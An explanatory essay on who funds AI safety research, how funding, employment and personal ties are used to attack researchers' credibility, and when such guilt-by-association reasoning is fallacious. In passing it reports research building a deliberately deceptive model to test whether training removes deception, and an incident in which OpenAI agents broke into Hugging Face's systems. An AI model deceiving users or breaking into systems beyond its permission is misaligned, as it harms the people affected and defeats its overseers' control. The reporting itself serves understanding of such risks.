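# Guilt by association in AI safety: how funding ties and coauthorship affect the credibility of researchers

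## Who pays for AI safety research, and how are its researchers connected?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Its best-known branch is alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people ask of them. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an alignment project by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He wanted to build a version of the company's model, Claude, that deceived its users on purpose, and then see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Other researchers test finished models for dangerous abilities, work out how to supervise models that nobody can fully trust, or draft rules for governments.

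Outside the AI companies, a small number of donors pay for much of AI safety research. The largest have links to the effective altruism movement, to fortunes made in AI, or to both. Some critics treat those links as a reason to distrust the research. Defenders call this guilt by association, which means rejecting a person's claim because of their connections without showing that the connections are relevant to the claim. Whether a tie exists, whether it lowers trust, and whether it changes results are separate questions.

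### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with money and time. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which rates charities by what they achieve per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to charity.

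Effective altruists took up AI safety through longtermism and rationalism. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If future people matter and there may be a great many of them, a small reduction in the chance of human extinction can be worth more, in expectation, than a certain but modest benefit today. Rationalism is an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Many rationalists are also effective altruists.

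AI is still only one of EA's causes, alongside global poverty and farmed animals. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. That is probably true of the past, but in 2026 the movement's largest funder expects to commit roughly a billion dollars each to AI and to GiveWell's recommended health charities.

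That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient does the research and recommends almost all of the couple's grants.

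The couple's early AI grants were meant to build a field as much as to fund research. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that about a decade ago they gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. A $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, followed in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that close involvement with a leading lab should make safety work more respectable and improve the career prospects of people who wanted to do it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, later told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that groups such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, would clearly not exist without philanthropy. If he is right, many safety researchers have a tie to EA money because few other funders were offering any.

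### The funders and their shares

The fullest list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Manifund is a grantmaking platform and appears on its own list. The percentages below are shares of the listed totals, which are about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
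|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1B | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 3% | $40M | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
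| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2% |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | 1% | $33M | 2% |

These numbers are rough. Many are Manifund's best guesses from public statements, and some money is counted twice because funders on the list give to one another. The Coefficient figure for 2025 combines two of its funds, one of which also pays for work other than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower count, with $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Using $351 million in the table would only lower Coefficient's 2025 share from 72 to 69 percent.

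The share fell to 54 percent in 2026 because other donors grew even faster than Coefficient. The fall slightly overstates how far the field has moved away from a single fortune, since some of Moskovitz's giving is counted in other rows of the table. Coefficient has itself described the concentration as a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it named Good Ventures as its largest funding partner and asked other philanthropists to back areas that Good Ventures is not well placed to support.

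The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and for most of its history distributed only the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, a panel of recommenders estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation, Tallinn adds his own estimates, and both are used to set the grant sizes. The 2025 round came to about $34 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share that went to AI at 86 percent. In the main round of 2026, Moskovitz joined as a second funder and provided $29.0 million, compared with Tallinn's $34.1 million. SFF, the second-best-known source of EA-adjacent money for AI safety, therefore now gets nearly half of its main-round funding from the person who also funds the best-known source.

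AI companies pay for safety research mostly by employing the researchers, and no reliable public total exists for those payrolls. The companies' outside grants are easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a shared AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, among them Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The chipmaker Nvidia promised in October 2026 to supply British researchers with computing power it valued at $250 million over five years. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is hard to class as either a company or a charity. The table's figure of $250 million for the foundation is an estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1.

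Governments run their own institutes and also make grants, often alongside the donors already named. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among its backers. In the United States, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each. Manifund's totals leave out government institutes and company payrolls, so the percentages above are shares of philanthropic funding. Coefficient's share of all AI safety research funding must be lower, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it.

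### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the field appeared to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a vocal supporter of effective altruism who said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. His FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund early that year to make longtermist grants, with MacAskill among its advisers. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many grants it had promised. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

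After the collapse, nonprofits that had planned around promised money did not get it. Those that had already been paid faced clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators demand the return of payments it made before it failed, so a charity might owe money it had already spent in good faith. People who had left other jobs because of the new funding now competed with everyone else for less money.

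EA's reputation also suffered, after years of steady growth. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, said in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall that has nonprofits* that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. That may be true of animal charities, but in AI safety, one funder still supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money on Manifund's list three years after FTX failed.

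### Anthropic's shares

The next wave of money has a closer connection to the research itself. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted a company that put safety first. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round that year, and Bankman-Fried's companies were early investors too. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of effective altruism, and he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have distanced themselves from it. The links are nonetheless easy to find. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* notes that Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge and that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a single EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. (Transformer's own primary funder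 is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.)

All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that those promises were worth about $37.8 billion. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. At the offer price, the promises were worth $112 billion, about sixty times the total that the funders in the table expect to give to AI safety this year.

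More money would come from Anthropic and its staff. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a three-part estimate from TechCrunch. A new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5 percent of the company's shares, worth about $80 billion at the price TechCrunch used. Employees may have pledged about $23 billion, and Anthropic might add about $53 billion by matching their gifts three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

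Very little of this has reached anyone yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders' promises are voluntary and revocable, and the sums will change with the share price. Not all of it will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that groups associated with EA and AI safety research stand to gain. Even one percent of the founders' pledges would be more than $1 billion, about what Coefficient plans to commit to AI in 2026.

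Some likely recipients examine Anthropic, which creates a potential conflict of interest. The company's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in it. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. Recipients have different rules about industry money. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts it from large AI companies, while the evaluator METR refuses it from the companies and their executives.

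TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different worry, that budgets for checking AI companies would rise and fall with the companies' share prices. A crash could then cut the money for scrutiny when the case for it was strongest. This is still a forecast, because Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. Berger rejects the suggestion that his organisation is "the Anthropic Foundation".

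### Conflicts of interest and other ties

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money, a job prospect or a close relationship, that could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has a conflict even if she rules fairly. Journals require authors to declare some of these links. A disclosable tie is a past link through funding, collaboration or employment that is recent enough to fall under such rules. AI safety researchers have several kinds of ties, and the rules cover some more clearly than others.

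The simplest tie is direct funding. In July 2026 Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest Coefficient has made for AI safety. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient is its only funder to start with, and that it hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later. Until then, Resolution has no other donor to turn to if it disagrees with Coefficient.

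A researcher can be tied to an AI company indirectly, through an intermediary such as a funder. Critics most often cite Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Coefficient, which distributes mainly his and Tuna's money, recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose work includes benchmarking models from Anthropic and its competitors. This links Epoch's staff to Anthropic even if they own none of its shares. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake, which Forbes valued at about $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said this was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple can no longer profit personally from the stake, but a higher Anthropic share price would still leave more money for the causes they care about, so a weaker, charitable interest remains.

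Employment ties include current jobs, past jobs and jobs that people might want. Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, and left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they mean that a researcher or grantmaker who criticises an organisation may be criticising a future employer. Disclosure forms don't cover jobs that a person only hopes to get.

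Companies can also give access instead of cash. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. An outside tester can hardly work without that access, so a company that can withdraw it has some leverage.

Personal ties are the hardest for outsiders to see. Open Philanthropy's page on its 2017 grant to OpenAI ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant. He and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, and he went to work at Anthropic in January 2025, according to the biography *Holden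 Karnofsky*. Readers know about the 2017 relationships because Open Philanthropy disclosed them, but in August 2017 it generally stopped including such disclosures in its public write-ups, so the absence of one from a later grant page is little evidence either way.

Coauthors each have some stake in how others receive their joint work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and produced a joint investigation. Each organisation now has a reason to defend the other's part in it. The strength of that reason varies a good deal between coauthors, who may be close collaborators of many years or just two of forty names on a paper.

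Shared beliefs can also connect people, even when no money or favours change hands. On a 2017 page, Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us" and counted this in favour of the grant. Transformer has similarly observed that many of the groups now monitoring Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with its staff. Conventional disclosure rules do not cover shared beliefs, and it would be odd if they did, since nearly everyone who studies a danger believes it deserves study. Shared beliefs can still affect which questions people ask and how soon they stop looking for mistakes.

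Commercial interest and moral conviction can push findings in different directions. A company that sells AI models gains most obviously from evidence that they are safe enough to release. Someone who has believed for years that AI threatens humanity may be quicker to accept evidence that a model is dangerous, and such evidence also helps to raise money for more research. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2019 that he identified as an effective altruist, and he now owns a large block of the company's shares, so he could be subject to both pressures. Some critics argue instead that alarm helps to sell AI, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Kevin Bass, the writer whose accusations Protos reported, alleges that the same money produces both frightening media stories, which raise the value of Anthropic's shares, and favourable safety reviews from the company's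 evaluator. An accusation of bias is therefore hard to check until the accuser says which findings the money is supposed to have distorted, and in which direction.

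## How have these ties been used against researchers in public?

Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same ties. In 2022, the critics were mainly AI ethics researchers, who thought EA money was speeding up the development of harmful systems. By September 2026, the Trump administration and its allies were using the ties against people who wanted development to slow down.

### From Wired to Washington

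A month after FTX went bankrupt, Wired published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* by Timnit Gebru (2022), a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. She wrote that effective altruism, an overwhelmingly white and male movement, had gained alarming influence. She argued that its ideology now drove the research agenda in AI and was "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

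EA donors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, so that part of Gebru's claim is easy to confirm. It is much harder to know whether the companies would have moved more slowly without the money. Gebru was attacking a field's priorities, and no particular researcher's findings depended on whether the money sped the companies up.

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon made a similar argument about named institutions, reporting that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In a second report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, he found staff with Open Philanthropy funding in all three Senate offices that majority leader Chuck Schumer had picked to look into AI. He also counted more than $15 million in Open Philanthropy grants that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had helped draft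 President Biden's executive order on AI.

The funding was real, but Bordelon relied on what people told him about its effects. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety, and one called it "an epic infiltration". The most specific charge came from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, who said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pushed staff toward catastrophic risks to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant in 2016. Both accounts could be true, because a centre can emphasise a long-standing interest more once a donor appears. That would not show that the money skewed anybody's findings.

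Several of Bordelon's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing money from EA-linked funders. Their anonymity makes their claims harder to check. It also means that some people who depend on EA money privately disagree with their funders.

Conservative outlets later reused much of this material. The technology site VentureBeat had noted in early 2024 that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, until the end of 2023. In September 2025, an anonymous former defence official in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism" in government. The best evidence for this was a 2017 speech in which Matheny had urged effective altruists to take government jobs. RAND answered that he wanted to encourage talented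 young people to enter public service, and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI. Two months later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to the Horizon Institute.

### A federal appointment and a set of subpoenas

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported a staff revolt at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano was a former OpenAI researcher and Open Philanthropy adviser. Anonymous sources said some staff had threatened to resign because they feared his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety the following month,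 and no wave of resignations became public.

Christiano had strong qualifications, including early work on training AI models with human feedback. He had also founded the research centre where METR began, a tie directly relevant to the job. An agency can handle a tie like that by keeping the official out of certain decisions, but the reported objection was mostly to his beliefs, which recusal would not address.

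In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, asking among other things about their funding and any link to Musk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small advocacy group called Encode, said publicly in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at his home. He said OpenAI also wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill.

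Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. Encode and another recipient, the Midas Project, both said Musk did not fund them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct. A court's reasonable interest in who pays for a brief hardly explains a demand for messages about a state bill.

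Encode did have an indirect tie to Musk through one of its backers, the Future of Life Institute, which has received money from him. A year later The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, cited the same institute's support as a sign that Encode belonged to the effective altruism network.

### Coxon's resignation and the White House memo

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old engineer who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. In a post on X that drew more than 170 million views, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Within days Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of several rival companies supported him.

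Some people suspected that Coxon's resignation was part of a campaign, though he had written that it was "not a marketing stunt". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), who develops AI himself, accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. But he argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before joining either company, and that the group had helped to stage his exit. The Stanford Review reported that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and that Encode's Calvin was among the first to share the post.

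The timing shows that Coxon prepared his announcement with at least one newspaper, as most people would if they wanted the public to notice. Goertzel's point about Coxon's earlier beliefs matters more, because many readers took Coxon for an ordinary engineer frightened by inside knowledge. If he already held those fears when he arrived, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw there.

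It does not weaken his claim that many of the people building AI share his fears, because other insiders can confirm or deny that. The Free Press Journal reported that a current employee at a leading lab put the odds of catastrophic harm above 10 percent. Two Google DeepMind safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also announced that they had left, citing similar concerns.

President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and predicted, in a post reprinted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), that people would soon find out whom AI's critics were working for. He named nobody. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

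The best-known phrase, "Doomer Industrial Complex", came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he used it for organisations with links to EA, which he argued were pushing for regulation that could handicap the United States. Many of these groups share funders, and many favour regulation. But donors who want regulation will look for people who already support it, so the pattern can't show that money changed anyone's mind.

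A week later, a memo by a Trump political adviser from outside the White House began to circulate inside it, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the EA network, and called their ties to it "The Anthropic knot".

Some of these ties are real, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky. But Dario Amodei was an early supporter and adviser of EA, and other people founded its first organisations. The adviser criticising him also complained that EA put "shrimp over families" and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, leaving readers to connect these to Amodei themselves. None of this affects whether his warnings about AI are right.

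Peter Singer defended effective altruism in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, where he wrote that he had at first taken the Defense Department's slogan for satire. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, which is a good answer to the charge that effective altruism cares little for living people. He also pointed out that Alan Turing had warned about superintelligent machines in the 1950s, decades before effective altruism existed.

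The campaign had less effect than its targets might have feared. Curi and Caputo described the attacks as a worry for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, but the listing went ahead in November. Not everyone in the White House shared the president's view of the warnings. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were among the officials who had met almost daily to discuss AI risks and were trying to persuade Trump to take a more hands-on approach.

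### The network maps

Online investigators traced grants, jobs and friendships. Kevin Bass started by tracing the ties of the evaluator METR. DataRepublican, an online activist who maps nonprofit networks, credited him when announcing a much larger map of effective altruism.

DataRepublican published the reasoning the night before the map was due. The argument is that effective altruists multiply the chance of human extinction by so many future lives that any probability above zero justifies almost anything, including conflicts of interest. Some longtermist arguments do have roughly this form, but a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent does not need such an argument, since most people would act on a danger of that size. A theory about what effective altruists must believe also cannot show that any of them distorted a result.

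DataRepublican also wrote in the essay that under a framework from Rethink Priorities, an EA-aligned think tank, 32 shrimp have the same moral weight as one human. That ratio follows from the group's published estimates, but those estimates are of how much welfare an animal of each species can experience, which is only one part of what a life is worth. DataRepublican acknowledged that Rethink Priorities says it is not giving absolute ratios of worth.

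The Stanford Review made the most detailed accusation against named researchers. It alleged a premeditated effort to use OpenAI's July security incident, an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The Review's targets included METR, Redwood Research, Encode and Guidelight, a small standards group that had helped organise the letter.

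A sample of the alleged links gives mixed results:

- Christiano and Dario Amodei did share a house and work together. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in 2017.
- Jaan Tallinn does not lead the Future of Life Institute, as the newspaper claimed. He is one of its several co-founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president.
- Jason Crawford, whom it called a "fellow effective altruist", is better known as a leader of the separate progress movement, which has argued with effective altruists about how much weight to give existential risk.
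- Page Hedley of Guidelight did work at Longview Philanthropy, and Longview did receive FTX money. But by the newspaper's own dates he arrived in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed.

In *Suggestions for individual donors from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient recommended METR to other donors and said that METR was not one of its grantees, though readers of such maps could easily assume that it was.

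Even the accurate links are not equally relevant. A large grant to Redwood is relevant to its independence. An EA Forum account, which the newspaper cited for five people or organisations, is weak evidence because anyone can open one. The newspaper also discussed one researcher's past romantic relationships, which created no conflict of interest in the work the newspaper was attacking.

None of this proves premeditation. People who had spent years predicting that AI agents would escape control had an obvious reason to react quickly when some did. The Stanford Review conceded that the proposed slowdown could well reduce existential risk. It then asked whether safety was a cover for the network's "ultimate motives" but didn't say what those motives were.

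By November, the maps of these ties also included journalists. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) had made a similar charge against organisations that warn about AI. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) then relayed Bass's claims about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose main funder is Coefficient. Tarbell publishes the newsletter Transformer, whose editor had called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Tarbell had also given $480,000 to an NPR podcast that devoted five of its first 11 episodes to the scandal around him.

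Dustin Moskovitz's money reached the podcast through two grantmakers, and the scandal was big enough to attract reporters without it. The Wall Street Journal had also covered the scandal, and later walked back key parts of its story. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, had a much closer tie to Anthropic, where his fiancé works, and he disclosed it on air.

### What the accusers stand to gain

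Critics on the left often object to billionaire philanthropy itself. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argued that the movement's concern increasingly extends only to other effective altruists. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* presented EA as a moral excuse for great wealth, though it acknowledged that this was not true of everyone in the movement. Researchers who study bias, surveillance and other present harms have a more direct interest, because they compete with AI safety for attention and grants. They may be right that the competition is unequal. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that funding for AI policy staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided".

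On the right, the most obvious motive for using these ties is electoral. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil during the midterm elections, partly because of his politics. But not all conservatives agree. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* connected the group behind the letter to effective altruism and reported an accusation that the movement hires Republicans "to provide them cover". By that reasoning, conservative support for regulation is further evidence of EA influence, and it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

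Industry critics have money at stake. Government ethics officials made Sacks's venture firm sell some but not all of its AI holdings, and some of his White House colleagues privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that he also compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Nick Frosst, who told VentureBeat that EA's worldview gave moral cover to amassing wealth, co-founded the AI company Cohere, which was competing with both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

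It would be easy to draw a map of the accusers as well. Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir. Sacks once edited the Review and has invested in Palantir. These links are at least as close as many of those on the EA maps, and they do not show that anyone coordinated an attack or that Sankar is wrong about AI. (Thiel would appear on both maps, since The New Republic lists him among the people who have funded parts of the EA movement.)

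### Denying, disclosing and distancing

A flat denial works best against a specific claim. Encode could deny that Musk had funded it, and anyone with evidence that he had could produce it. It is much less convincing to deny belonging to a movement that has no official members.

Disclosing a tie lets readers judge it for themselves, but it also gives accusers material. Freedom Bunker quoted Transformer's own ethics page to show who funded Transformer, and The Stanford Review found Encode's backers in a list Encode had made public. Both organisations' funding would have been harder to trace if they had published less. This gives researchers a reason to disclose as little as they can, unless readers also learn to distrust those who don't disclose.

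Many people have chosen to drop the EA name instead. Compact's *misanthropic altruism* attributes this to scandals, above all FTX, and adds that the ideas have outlasted the label. Some people also disagree with other effective altruists, for example over whether anyone should be building advanced AI, while others expect listeners to discount their views once they declare a side. The label can also mislead people about what members believe. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Critics of the movement distance themselves from it too. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher, told Politico that he now calls his field "systems safety" because EA had tainted the term "AI safety".

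Anthropic has had the most trouble distancing itself from effective altruism (EA). In a 2025 Wired article, Daniela Amodei said that she was no expert on EA, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles for Claude, said EA was "not a theme" of the company. Neither has to accept the label, but Amodei was married to Karnofsky, her brother had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

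Some of the harshest replies came from effective altruists, who had no objection to the ties. Several called the answers evasive or dishonest, and one wrote that they made it harder to trust Anthropic to be honest when the stakes were higher. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist also found the quotations misleading, but added that interviews with journalists looking for damning remarks are hard to handle well.

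Concealing a tie can do more damage than the tie itself because it can make people doubt what a person says on unrelated subjects. Someone who learns that Anthropic's president is married to a prominent effective altruist may discount her views on EA charities or AI risk, but if they decide that she played the connection down, they may also doubt her on the company's security or finances, where the marriage is irrelevant. In Anthropic's case, the only evidence for this is a set of comments from people who already cared about EA, so it is a poor guide to how the wider public reacted. Still, the distancing did not protect the company. When the White House memo appeared 18 months later, Curi and Caputo printed the Wired denials next to a list of the ties.

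The movement's own organisations have since tried being more open instead. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that he saw the attacks as a chance to do this because "people are curious to learn about us now". He conceded that some of EA's ideas are strange enough for people to misinterpret them in good faith.

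## When is it reasonable to discount a claim because of who makes it?

The network maps showed that many AI safety researchers have links to the same donors, but not why a link should make anyone doubt a particular finding. Philosophers have long argued over when such doubt is reasonable, mostly in discussions of the ad hominem argument, which answers a claim by attacking the person who makes it.

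Guilt by association is one kind of ad hominem. Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy* points out that the association can be true, so rejecting a researcher's claim only because they took a donor's money is a fallacy even if they did take it. The genetic fallacy is judging an idea by where it came from, and Palomar College's *The Ad Hominem Family* gives it as another name for the whole ad hominem group. Someone who rejected a method of monitoring AI models only because an effective altruist invented it would commit both fallacies.

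"Circumstantial ad hominem" has two meanings. In many textbooks it means pointing to a vested interest. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* gives the example of dismissing a person's case for a bigger military budget because they work in a munitions factory. Walton's (2010) *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* uses the term for a clash between what people say and what they do, as when a parent who smokes tells her child not to. Dario Amodei is open to both charges. He owns shares in one of the companies that set the pace of AI development, and he runs that company while calling for a slower pace.

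Whether it is fair to criticize the person making a claim depends on what the critic concludes from the criticism. In Walton's example, a mother who smokes tells her child not to. The child has a point if he only doubts her sincerity, though she could answer that nicotine is addictive, which is one more reason not to start. He commits a fallacy if he decides that her case against smoking is worthless, because she may have excellent evidence that it harms the lungs. Walton therefore tells readers to check whether a critic concludes only that a person's credibility is open to question or makes the stronger claim that what the person said is false.

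*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* goes further and argues that people hardly ever draw the stronger conclusion, so no such fallacy exists. One of its examples is a lecturer who told an audience that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. He later agreed that he had wanted the audience to scrutinise those critics' arguments with special care. That may be a fair account of the lecture, but it doesn't fit some of the attacks on AI safety. When President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and said people would soon find out whom the critics worked for, he was dismissing the warnings, not asking people to scrutinise them.

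### Arguments and testimony

An argument gives reasons that its audience can examine. If a mathematician offers a proof that a monitoring scheme catches every attack of a certain type, the proof's validity doesn't depend on who paid for it. Testimony is different because the speaker's word is the evidence. If an evaluator says that its staff spent three weeks with an unreleased model and saw no sign of sabotage, outsiders can't repeat those three weeks, so they have to judge the evaluator. In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) says listeners should ask whether an authority is competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest is relevant to sincerity and fairness, so it is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it does not make the statement false.

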